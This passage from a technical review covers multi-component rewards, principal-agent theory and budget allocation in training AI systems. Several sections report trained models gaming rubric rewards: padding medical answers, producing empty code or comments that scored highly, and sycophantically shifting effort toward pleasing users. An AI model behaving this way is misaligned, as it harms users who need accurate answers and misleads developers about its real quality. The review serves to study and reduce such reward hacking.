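| Best earlier method | 6,673 | 2,251 |
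| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |

The Hybrid Reward Architecture trained on about 150 million frames, compared with 800 million for A3C, a standard method with a single value estimate. It divided the full game, which has around 10⁷⁷ states, into nearly 1,800 value functions with about 1,000 states each, few enough to store in tables.

Besides having separate learners, the architecture differed in its built-in knowledge about objects and its extra heads that encouraged exploration, so the fruit task is the fairer comparison. In Ms. Pac-Man, the value functions also estimated the results of random movement, so the record score is no evidence that local Q-learning is harmless.

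Summing over heads also caused a misallocation of effort unrelated to attractors. In an early version, scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell. When only a few pellets remained, their combined value was too small to outweigh the penalties for ghosts, so the agent avoided the ghosts and failed to finish the level. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined value of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight on ghosts from −1,000 to −10.

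Later methods kept a separate head for each component but stopped maximizing each one separately. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) update every component using the same next action, the one with the highest total value across components, and prove that the expected total then converges to the optimal value. Their method outperformed the Hybrid Reward Architecture on Atari games. But it also learns how the components' returns vary together, so the shared action may explain only part of the gain.

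### Critics with several heads

Most current designs with separate value estimates are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value estimate that serves as the baseline for advantages. In PPO, the critic predicts the return of the policy that the agent is currently following. A multi-head critic makes one such prediction per component. No head takes a maximum of its own, so the waiting fault doesn't arise. If an agent always waited in the example, both heads would learn that the state is worth 0. As soon as the agent happened to take A, that action would have an advantage of 1, and training would make it more likely. (GRPO has no critic, so it avoids the fault too.)

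A related error can occur in methods that keep two critics and use the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. If the first critic's estimates for two components are 5 and 1, and the second's are 2 and 3, the totals are 6 and 5, so the method should use 5. Taking the lower estimate for each component instead gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is below both totals. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a version of soft actor-critic with this error did significantly worse than the original. They corrected it by taking all the component values from whichever critic has the lower total. With a further change to handle conflicts between the heads during training, the method matched or slightly beat the original across eight simulated control tasks.

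If every head predicted perfectly, the component advantages would add up to the advantage from a single perfect critic, so separate heads don't change which policy is best under a weighted sum. They can help by making predictions more accurate, as in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), where an image generator trained with three heads outperformed one with a single shared head on all three rewards. They also let designers examine each component's predictions or combine the advantages in ways other than a plain sum.

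*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for a robot's locomotion, manipulation and footstep timing. It normalizes the three advantages before adding them, much as GDPO does. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) instead rescales all the advantages by one common factor, which preserves their ratios.

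Even when each component's head is accurate, the components may push the policy's parameters in opposing directions. Suppose the update for running speed is (1, 0) and the update for saving energy is (−1, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on speed. Munn and colleagues remove the part of the lower-priority update that opposes the higher-priority one. If speed has priority, the energy update becomes (0, 1) and the total becomes (1, 1). Over 13 simulated robot tasks, their method beat ordinary PPO by 4.6% on average, and the gain tended to be larger where the components conflicted more.

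Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, measured separately what the heads and a new way of combining them contribute. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and one for staying within 8,000 tokens:

| Training | Accuracy | Within 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.1% |
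| PPO with one value head | 54.5% | 83.6% |
| PPO with two value heads | 55.7% | 87.2% |
| Two heads and the new combination rule | 61.1% | 90.2% |

The second head improved both scores slightly, but the model still solved fewer problems than before training. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the new rule, which compares the two advantages at every token. The rule adds them as usual if they have the same sign, but if the signs differ, the length advantage can only shrink the correctness advantage towards zero, never reverse it. For example, with advantages of −0.5 for correctness and 1 for length, a plain sum gives 0.5 and encourages the token, while the new rule gives about −0.02.

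On a tool-use task, the same rule raised accuracy from 86.8% with two heads alone to 88.3%, but the model also made more tool calls, 0.56 per question instead of 0.41.

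## What happens to qualities that no component measures?

Changing the weights, normalizing the components or using separate learners does not reward a quality that no component measures. A developer who scores answers for correctness, brevity and format may also want them to be polite and to admit uncertainty, but the model gets no reward for either. Economists have studied the same problem in employees whose pay depends on only part of their work.

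### Paying for one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they thought teachers would otherwise drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

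In the model, an agent (here the teacher) chooses a vector of efforts e = (e₁, …, eₙ), one number for each task. The work costs the agent C(e) and brings the employer, or principal, a benefit B(e). The principal can't see the efforts, only signals such as test scores, which depend on effort plus random noise. The wage is

α₁x₁ + … + αₘxₘ + β,

with a pay rate αₖ for each signal xₖ and a fixed part β. If each signal equals the effort on one task plus noise, the agent works on task k until one more unit of effort costs as much as it pays.

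Suppose the cost depends only on total attention, e₁ + e₂, so an extra hour adds the same cost whether the teacher spends it on tested skills or on creative thinking. If the teacher is paid only for tested skills, the teacher will spend every hour on them. The teacher will spend time on both only if the pay rate is the same for both. Since creative thinking earns nothing, the rate for tested skills must also be zero.

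Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work and will divide it as the principal asks, so in their model a fixed wage still produces some teaching. They prove that a fixed wage is the best linear contract when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

If the tasks compete less directly, some pay for the measured one is worthwhile. Leaving noise aside, the best rate is

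α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the principal. The fraction, a ratio of second derivatives of the cost, gives the effort that the agent withdraws from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Let B₁ and B₂ both be 1. If the agent withdraws half a unit, the best rate is 0.5, and if it withdraws a whole unit, the best rate is zero. But when work on one task makes the other easier, the agent might add half a unit instead, and the best rate rises to 1.5.

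The principal can also protect a hard-to-measure task by limiting whatever competes with it. For example, an employer who can't measure the main job well can ban personal phone calls, so the employee gains less by neglecting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the weaker the pay for performance, the more such activities the employer should exclude. In their example, the employer should allow the less valuable of two private activities and ban the more valuable one, because the employee would spend too much time on it. Similarly, capping a scored component when training an agent can protect a quality that isn't scored.

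### Measures that point in the wrong direction

A performance measure can also respond to every task but in the wrong proportions. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes any measure by its risk (how noisy it is) and its distortion. The distortion is given by the angle θ between two vectors. The first lists how much a unit of effort on each task adds to the real value, and the second lists how much it adds to the measure.

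In a simple version, each task has its own quadratic cost and the agent doesn't mind risk. The best contract then achieves cos²θ of the attainable surplus, where θ is the angle between the vector of the tasks' values and the vector of the measure's responses to them. If two tasks add equally to the value, (1, 1), and the measure responds only to the first, (1, 0), the angle is 45° and half the surplus is lost. A measure of (10, 0) loses just as much because the angle is the same. A measure of (1, 0.5), which responds half as strongly to the second task as to the first, achieves 90%.

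### Omitted attributes in an AI system's reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that acts only to increase its reward. A person values L attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The paper proves that if the agent's optimization settles at a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the agent could increase its reward by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

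Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with 3 each of those and 6 each of the other two, for a total of 18. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20. But the reward keeps rising past that point, so the system continues until it has about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

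The loss is limited here because pushing an attribute below zero frees no more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, every trade-off must eventually become a bad one, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

They propose two remedies. The first is for the agent to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is hard when nobody has listed them. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward. If each revision rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource, and the agent holds the rest constant, the process converges to the best state, where all the attributes have equal value per unit of resource, as the rule of equal marginal returns requires.

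### Wang and Huang's proposition

Language models fall somewhere between the willing teacher and the pure optimizer, because they already have many good habits before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, include this in a model with four basic assumptions:

- The output has N separate qualities.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, fewer than N.
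- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's effort is limited.

Each quality depends on its own effort, with diminishing returns. The designer values quality i at wᵢ, and the reward gives it a weight rᵢ if a component measures it. Wang and Huang then assume that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum with the effective weights

w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured quality,

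w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

The alignment gap λ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the agent follows the designer's values, and near 1 only the reward.

The main proposition is that the agent gives every unmeasured quality at most as much effort as the designer's best division does, and strictly less if all qualities get some effort in both divisions. The proof uses the ratio of each quality's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − λ for unmeasured qualities and higher for measured ones. If an unmeasured quality got more effort than in the best division, its marginal return per unit of weight would be lower. This is possible only if the shadow price of effort had fallen below 1 − λ times its value in the best division. At that price, every measured quality would also get more effort, and the total would exceed the budget.

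Take two equally valued qualities with square-root returns and 100 units of effort. A component with a reward weight of 1 measures the first, nothing measures the second, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The effective weights are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Since effort is proportional to the squared weight, it divides 80/20 instead of 50/50. Other gaps and reward weights give:

| Alignment gap | Reward weight on the measured quality | Effective weights | Effort, measured / unmeasured | Value to the designer |
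|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division | – | 1 and 1 | 50 / 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 and 0.9 | 55 / 45 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 and 0.1 | 99 / 1 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 and 0.5 | 99 / 1 | 10.9 |

Raising the reward weight tenfold does about as much damage as widening the gap from 0.5 to 0.9.

Wang and Huang say the result follows inevitably from assumptions that no alignment researcher should deny. The formula for the effective weights is much easier to dispute, because it implies, for example, that the agent cares about all the unmeasured qualities in exactly the right proportions, which nobody has established for a language model.

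### Does an index above 1 mean too much effort?

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective to true weight the distortion index:

Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ / wᵢ.

A designer could calculate the index before deployment by estimating the reward weights from the reward model and the true weights from experts' answers. By one corollary, when all qualities have the same returns curve, a measured quality gets more effort than it should if its index is above 1 and less if its index is below 1.

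The corollary is false. Take three equally valued qualities, again with square-root returns and a gap of 0.5. The reward weights are 2 on the first and 100 on the second, and nothing measures the third:

| Quality | Reward weight | Distortion index | Best share of effort | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.5 | 33.3% | 0.09% |
| Second | 100 | 50.5 | 33.3% | 99.90% |
| Third | None | 0.5 | 33.3% | 0.01% |

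The first quality loses almost all its effort despite having an index of 1.5, because the second quality's index is far higher. The opposite error can also occur. In the example with two qualities, a reward weight of 0.5 gives the measured quality an index of only 0.75, but its share of effort rises from 50% to 69%.

What matters is how a quality's index compares with the others. Large reward weights raise the shadow price of effort, so a quality gets more than its best share only if

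Dᵢ > μ* / μ,

where μ* is the shadow price in the agent's division and μ the one in the best division. In the example with three qualities, this ratio is about 29, far above 1.5. In the original example with two qualities it is 0.79, which is why the measured quality gains effort with an index of exactly 1. The proof of the corollary shows that effort rises with effective weight, but doesn't allow for the change in the shadow price.

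The ratio always lies between the lowest and highest index because the agent can't increase or decrease its effort on everything at once. The quality with the highest index therefore gets too much effort, and the one with the lowest gets too little. Unmeasured qualities always have the lowest index, so they get too little effort and the main proposition still holds.

Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy also holds, because it compares two qualities. If human raters find it hard to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the reward overweights pleasing the user relative to accuracy, and the agent shifts effort toward pleasing the user.

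A second proposition concerns agents with many tools. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a quality, ten tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. An evaluation with one check per tool then covers 18% of the qualities for ten tools and 2% for 100. Wang and Huang conclude that, as tools are added, the distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage.

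But the loss can shrink as coverage falls, because a reward that covers very few qualities diverts little effort from the rest. With equal values, square-root returns, a gap of 0.5 and a reward weight of 1 on each measured quality, the agent loses 4.9% of the attainable value with ten tools and 0.9% with 100.

### When neglect is milder

Effort on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. For instance, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Suppose that half the effort on the measured quality also counts towards the unmeasured one, whose score becomes √(e₂ + 0.5e₁). The designer's best division is then 100/0, and an agent with a gap of 0.5 also chooses it. Wang and Huang expect some under-investment to persist whenever the link between qualities is imperfect, but there is none in this case. If only a fifth of the effort carries over, the best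 division is about 69/31, but the agent still chooses 100/0.

An agent's own bias can also offset the reward's bias. *The value of non value maximizing managers* (2026) argues that investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares too much about the worse-measured activity, such as social impact. They can then tie pay strongly to profit without distorting the manager's choices. In the example with the 80/20 split, an agent that valued the unmeasured quality at 2 instead of 1 would return to 50/50.

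Splitting the work is another option. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two workers should give one the easiest tasks to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the hardest tasks to measure. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, study several copies of one language model, each with its own reward based only on coarse features of the output. They prove that combining the copies' outputs can achieve a result that no single reward of this kind could produce, for example by merging outputs that each have only some of the desired characteristics.

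### Evidence from trained models

Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a distortion index, but Nadaf redefines it as how poorly a set of tests covers each quality. The experiments with the library examine reward models, not agents trained on them.

The closest evidence comes from models trained on rubrics. A rubric score can mislead because the judge makes mistakes or because the rubric omits something. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining mechanisms this different into a single reward-hacking rate.

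Mahmoud and colleagues separated the two by training a model on medical questions with a strong judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel's ratings on a seven-point scale show where the trained model got worse:

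| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. The share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. This fits the theory, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the rubrics to see whether the model would then neglect different qualities, and they trained only once with each setup.

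*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger drop and tests several explanations. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its score for covering a benchmark's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

Small edits to the untrained model's answers showed which qualities the reward did not measure. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion penalized it, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Naming one more specific item, without any analysis, raised it by 7.3.

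Missing criteria explain only part of the drop. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and rewarded a group only if a response met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, although the rubric measured nothing new. Their full method also cancels a group's reward if the response has a fault such as delaying urgent care. With that method the model scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

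A shortage of tokens can't be the whole cause either, since the trained model wrote four times as much as it did before training. Extra material can make the important advice harder to find even when the model has room for both. In Wang and Huang's model, each quality depends only on the effort spent on it, so the model leaves out this kind of conflict between qualities in the finished answer.

The harm also depends on the subject. In the same study, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in medicine but the trained one in dialogue and writing. They disagreed on science.

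A rubric can also include a quality but give it too little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts and sorted the criteria into five groups. The total score kept rising while the score for communication style stagnated and the score on criteria for conciseness fell. They then tried two remedies, one that normalizes each group of criteria and gives all groups equal influence, and one that adds a reward model trained on people's overall preferences. Average results on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, late in training were:

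| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Rubric total | 67.4 |
| Rubric groups with equal influence | 72.5 |
| Preference model alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric total plus preference model | 78.1 |
| Rubric groups plus what only the preference model captures | 79.6 |

Rebalancing the rubric helped, but a signal that reflects qualities the rubric doesn't list helped more. Arena-Hard also compares whole answers, so it may favour models trained on overall preferences.

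*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that, under standard rubric training, an independent measure of quality rose, peaked and then fell while the training score kept improving, much as total value did in the recommendation example. The same curve could appear if the independent judge's errors changed along with the model. The paper proposes scoring each training step on a random part of the rubric. This makes the criteria harder to exploit with a template but doesn't add any that are missing. In the chat experiment by Xia and colleagues, dropping half the criteria raised the late average from 67.4 to 69.5.

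This neglect often goes unnoticed because few researchers look for it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving the quality of AI-written code, found that only 15 of 124 studies measured any quality they had not targeted. The security studies it tabulated did not report readability or running time, and the efficiency studies did not report security or readability. The review also describes a model that was rewarded only for code quality and produced empty code or comments, which scored very well.

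## When does a fixed budget for each component waste effort?

A designer who worries that an agent will neglect a component can reserve resources for it, for instance by setting aside 500 of a model's 4,000 tokens for checking the layout. The reserve costs nothing if the best division would have given the layout 500 tokens anyway. But the best division usually changes from one question to the next, and a fixed reserve does not. The same problem arises with time, money and training rollouts. (Limits on a component's influence or reward don't reserve any effort, so they can't waste it in this way.)

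### A split that is right only on average

In the square-root example with 100 units of effort per episode, suppose that correctness has weight 3 and format has weight 1 in half of the episodes, and that the weights are reversed in the other half. An agent that can move effort freely splits it 90/10 between correctness and format in the first kind of episode and 10/90 in the second. If a designer has to choose one split for all episodes, the best choice is 50/50, because both weights average 2.

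| Division of effort | Value with weights 3 and 1 | Value with weights 1 and 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 or 10/90, depending on the episode | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| Always 50/50 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Always 75/25 | 31.0 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Always 90/10 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 25.3 |

The 50/50 split loses 10.6% in every episode, although the free agent also spends half its effort on each component on average. At 50/50, one more unit of effort on correctness returns 0.212 in the first kind of episode and 0.071 in the second, and the figures are reversed for format. Both components' marginal returns average 0.141, so a designer who checked only the averages would miss the loss. A fixed split of effort between two components is harmless only if their marginal returns are equal at that split in every situation.

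A fixed split loses more when the weights differ more between episodes. If the two components have weights of 1.5 and 1 that swap between episodes, the 50/50 split loses only 1.9%. With weights of 10 and 1, it loses 22.6%.

To do better than the fixed split, the agent has to recognize which situation it is in. Choosing 90/10 when 10/90 is correct earns 19.0, so an agent that always chooses between these two splits must guess right about 74% of the time to beat 50/50. Allowing for uncertainty is safer. If the agent is 60% sure that correctness has the higher weight, the expected weights are 2.2 and 1.8, and a split of about 60/40 earns 28.4 on average.

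### Budgets that follow the state

*Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier and Lu, 2016) studies an advertiser who divides a fixed budget among many users. The paper models each user as a Markov decision process, in which the user moves between states, such as searching for a product and being interested in it, with probabilities that depend on the advertiser's actions. The usual method for limited resources requires setting a spending limit for each user in advance. Boutilier and Lu's budgeted decision process instead calculates V(s, b), the highest expected value the advertiser can get from a user in state s by spending b on average.

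The value V is provably concave in the budget b, so each further unit of budget adds no more than the last. This holds even when spending below some threshold earns nothing. Suppose an action costs 60 units and earns 1 point, and anything cheaper earns nothing. An advertiser who takes the action for a random half of users spends an average of 30 units per user and earns an average of half a point. Choosing users at random thus makes average earnings rise steadily with average spending instead of jumping at 60 units, but only if the budget limits the average spent per user and not the amount spent on each one.

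Because V is concave, a simple greedy procedure finds the best allocation. Every user starts with a budget of zero. The procedure then calculates what the next increase in each user's budget would add per unit of money,

[V(s, b′) − V(s, b)] / (b′ − b),

and gives the increase to the user with the highest ratio, repeating this until the money runs out. This is the rule of equal marginal returns, carried out one step at a time. The advertiser can also reallocate, by running the procedure again after every stage with the users' new states and the money that remains.

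Boutilier and Lu first simulated 1,000 users who all started in the same state, so that every user began with the same budget. The methods differed in what happened next:

| Total budget | Spending follows each user's state | With reallocation as well | Fixed amount per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,210 | 8,579 | 4,106 |
| 2,000 | 10,905 | 11,019 | 4,429 |
| 5,000 | 15,692 | 15,658 | 5,270 |
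| 10,000 | 18,110 | 17,942 | 6,329 |

Holding each user to the original amount cut the value by half or more. In one run with an average of 10 per user, the flexible plan gave about a third of the users more than 10. Reallocation added little value here except at the smallest budget, but it kept total spending within the limit in all 100 runs. Without it, spending exceeded the limit in 13 of 30 runs, once by 11.7%. When the users started in 12 different states, the greedy allocation earned 8% to 13% more than equal budgets.

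The gains were smaller in a model with about 452,000 states, built from a large advertiser's records. The greedy allocation earned 5% to 7% more than equal budgets, and holding each user to the original amount made almost no difference. Reallocation lowered the value. For example, with the smaller of two budgets, the value fell from 113,358 to 99,236, below the 106,373 from equal budgets. The advertising had little influence on what these users did, so there was less to gain from responding to their states.

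### More computation for harder decisions

Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, prove a version of the two-situation argument for an agent that can process each observation several times before it acts. Suppose a share ε of states are hard and need K processing steps, while the rest need only one. An ideal agent that knows which states are hard uses

b = 1 + ε(K − 1)

steps on average and loses nothing. Any schedule that ignores the state, and uses no more steps on average, loses at least

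εΔ(1 − b/K),

where Δ sets how much the agent loses by stopping early in a hard state.

In one example, four states are equally likely. Three are worth 1 point after a single step, and the fourth is worth a quarter of a point per step, for up to four steps. Taking one step in each of the first three states and four in the fourth averages 1.75 steps and earns the full point every time. A schedule that ignores the state and also averages 1.75 steps earns at most 0.859 points on average. Varying the number of steps at random doesn't help, since three quarters of the extra steps go to states that don't need them.

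The trained agents had to learn when to stop. They could take at most eight steps per decision, with a small penalty for each step, and averaged 3.3 steps over 12 tasks. Compared with agents that used the best fixed number of steps for each task, they earned more reward on seven tasks, the same on one and less on four. Only three of the seven improvements were statistically significant.

Much of the apparent benefit of adaptive stopping came from using more computation rather than from choosing where to use it. On a task in which a robot picks up a cube, adaptive stopping raised the reward from 0.421 to 0.472, but the agent without it always took one step per decision, while the adaptive agent averaged 3.6. A separately trained agent that took four steps for every decision reached 0.491. In another test, Salla and Stepputtis forced the agents to stop after one step on the decisions where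 they would have used the most steps. Over nine tasks, this reduced the reward by 0.046 more than forcing an early stop on the same number of random decisions. The difference shrank to 0.012 when both sets of decisions lost the same amount of computation. The theorem is sound, but a good fixed number of steps wasted little on these tasks.

### Dividing money among the phases of a task

Many software agents work in phases, and each phase costs money. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *ZEBRA*, divide a fixed sum among four phases of a programming task: planning, breaking the problem into parts, writing the code and refining it. Before work begins, a language model estimates how many tokens each phase needs to reach 50% and 90% of its potential quality. A program fits a curve with diminishing returns to these estimates,

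f(x) = a(1 − e^(−bx)),

where x is the money for the phase, a is the highest quality it can reach and b is how fast it gets there. The marginal return is ab·e^(−bx). The program then searches for the shadow price λ at which the phases' amounts add up to the budget. A phase gets nothing if ab is below λ.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tried a version that multiplies the phases' contributions, on the grounds that one failed phase can spoil the whole program. They tested both on 150 tasks, with 15 runs each and half the money that the agents would otherwise have spent:

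| How the money was divided | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No limit on spending | 57.2 |
| ZEBRA, contributions multiplied | 54.0 |
| Fixed shares based on earlier spending | 52.9 |
| ZEBRA, contributions added | 52.6 |
| A language model chose the amounts directly | 50.4 |
| Equal shares | 48.8 |

Equal shares wasted so much that they still scored below both versions of ZEBRA when given 60% more money.

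A comparison by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen closely resembles the two-situation example. ZEBRA gave the refining phase 30% to 45% of the money on easy tasks and 60% to 66% on harder ones. They also tested a fixed split that gave each phase its average share on every task. The fixed split did as well as ZEBRA on easy tasks. On medium and hard tasks, it retained 9 to 22 percentage points less of the score agents reached without a spending limit than ZEBRA did.

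But another fixed split did much better. It gave each phase the same share of spending as when money was unlimited, which put 71% into refining. This split matched the additive version of ZEBRA and came within about a point of the other version. So much of the average split's loss probably came from its particular shares, which gave refining only 51%, rather than from keeping them fixed.

A fixed split lost almost nothing on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The agents worked in three phases, and ZEBRA's shares of the budget averaged 31%, 39% and 30%, with almost no change between easy and hard questions. Splitting the budget into equal thirds scored practically the same. The theory allows this exception, since the marginal returns seem to have been nearly equal at that split in every situation.

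Finding a better split also costs money. At the tighter budget limit, the language model's estimates cost about a third as much as the budget, and the main results do not subtract this cost. When the budget had to cover the estimates too, ZEBRA kept its lead over the language model's own split at the looser limit, but its lead on HotpotQA was no longer significant at the tighter one. Limiting each phase separately also leaves money unused when a phase can't spend its share. The language model's own split left 30% of the budget unspent, and ZEBRA's left 20%.

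### Shares that are too small to use

Splitting a budget evenly can waste all of it if each part needs a minimum amount to make any progress. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, call this the budget-splitting trap. They tried to improve a language-model agent without retraining it, by searching for better instructions to put around the model. The instructions had four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and control rules such as not repeating an action that had no effect. An automatic search proposed changes and tested them in rollouts. Success rates on 134 new household tasks in a text-based simulator, ALFWorld, were:

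| What the search could change | Rollouts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 64.2% |
| One undivided text | 64 | 64.2% |
| Four parts, with 16 rollouts each | 64 | 65.7% |
| Control rules only | 64 | 72.4% |
| Control rules only | 32 | 76.1% |

Accepting a single change took about 16 rollouts, six to compare the old and new text and ten to score the new text again. With a budget of exactly 16 rollouts for each part, the search accepted no changes and left all four parts empty. The resulting agent was identical to the original, so the difference between 64.2% and 65.7% is noise.

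The explanation for the failed split is convincing, but the benefit of concentrating the budget is less certain. Only the result with 32 rollouts was statistically significant, and it is odd that twice as many rollouts gave a smaller gain. The search over one undivided text could use all 64 rollouts freely and improved nothing, so removing the internal limits was not enough without directing the budget to the right part. Finding that part meant testing each of the four alone with 32 rollouts, or 128 in all, which is twice the budget that the method was supposed to save. In a further test with 120 rollouts, 30 for each part, the search did accept some changes, but the agent scored 62.7%, compared with 67.2% for the original, and the difference was not significant.

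How the budget is divided doesn't matter if no part gives a useful return. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, Nguyen and colleagues gave all 64 rollouts to the control rules, and the search still found no change worth accepting. The score was 0.535, against 0.518 for the original agent, a difference within the noise. They attribute this result to the agent's mistakes, which they say did not follow a pattern that a general rule could correct.

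### Training rollouts for different questions

GRPO normally uses the same number of rollouts for every training question. That is a fixed resource budget, and it wastes rollouts on questions that the model always or never gets right, because their scores don't vary. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoBA-RL*, instead estimate what B rollouts are worth on a question that the model answers correctly with probability p:

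V = (1 − e^(−B·p(1 − p)/τ)) · D(p).

The first factor levels off as B grows, and τ controls how quickly. It grows fastest for questions with a success rate of 50%. If D is the same for both, the first rollout on such a question adds about five times as much value as the first on a question with a success rate of 95%. The second factor, D, weights questions by their success rate, favouring easier ones early in training and harder ones as the model improves. Each rollout then goes to the question where it adds the most value, as in the greedy procedure for advertising.

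On five sets of mathematics problems, the method raised average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 42.2% to 46.8%. Three other models gained between 3.8 and 4.7 points. With a budget of 2,048 rollouts, the method reached 45.5%, compared with 42.8% for GRPO with 4,096.

Yao and colleagues also tested versions in which D did not respond to the model's progress. Two constant preferences gave 44.2% and 45.2%, and a preference that changed on a preset schedule gave 45.4%. Moving from hard questions to easy ones gave 44.5%. So around half to two thirds of the improvement came from dropping equal shares, and the rest came from adjusting the division as the model learned.

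### Scarcity and bad estimates

In the square-root example, a 50/50 split loses 10.6% whether the budget is 100 units or 10,000, because the curve never levels off. Accuracy does level off, so in practice a fixed split matters most when resources are scarce. ZEBRA had no clear advantage on easy programming tasks until the budget fell to 30% of normal. Wan and colleagues also found that their token allocation helped most when tokens were scarce. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), models answered each question several times, and a greedy rule gave more attempts to questions on which their answers disagreed. This raised average accuracy by up to 2.3% compared with giving every question the same number of attempts, with gains mostly at budgets of about four to eight attempts per question.

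When the budget is large, a fixed split can work better than one based on inaccurate estimates. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small network that predicts how much each question will gain from more tokens. Allocating tokens based on these predictions beat equal limits when the average was between 16 and 96 tokens per question. Equal limits became better somewhere between 96 and 128 tokens, which the paper attributes to errors in the predictions.

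The formula that turns estimates into a division can also be wrong. *Plan and Budget* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) splits the tokens for one answer among sub-questions, assuming that b tokens reduce the uncertainty about a sub-question to c/b^β. It derives a share for each sub-question proportional to (cβ)^(1/(β+1)). This is correct only when β is the same for every sub-question, because otherwise the shadow price does not cancel out. Take two sub-questions with c = 1, one with β = 1 and an easier one with β = 3, and a budget of 100 tokens. The formula gives the easier one 57 tokens, while equalizing marginal returns gives it 12. The formula's split leaves about twice as much total uncertainty. Because c and β are unknown, the paper's experiments use preset schedules that give more tokens to earlier sub-questions, rather than the formula directly.

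### When a reserve beats a shared budget

Sharing a budget can be worse than splitting it if one part always uses it first. Reasoning models write their reasoning before the answer, so under a shared limit the reasoning can use up all the tokens. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B a limit of 512 tokens on school mathematics problems. It solved 93.1% when it answered directly and 56.9% when it reasoned first. When reasoning first, the model finished within the limit in 37.4% of cases and was right in 99.0% of those, compared with 31.8% of the cases where the limit cut it off.

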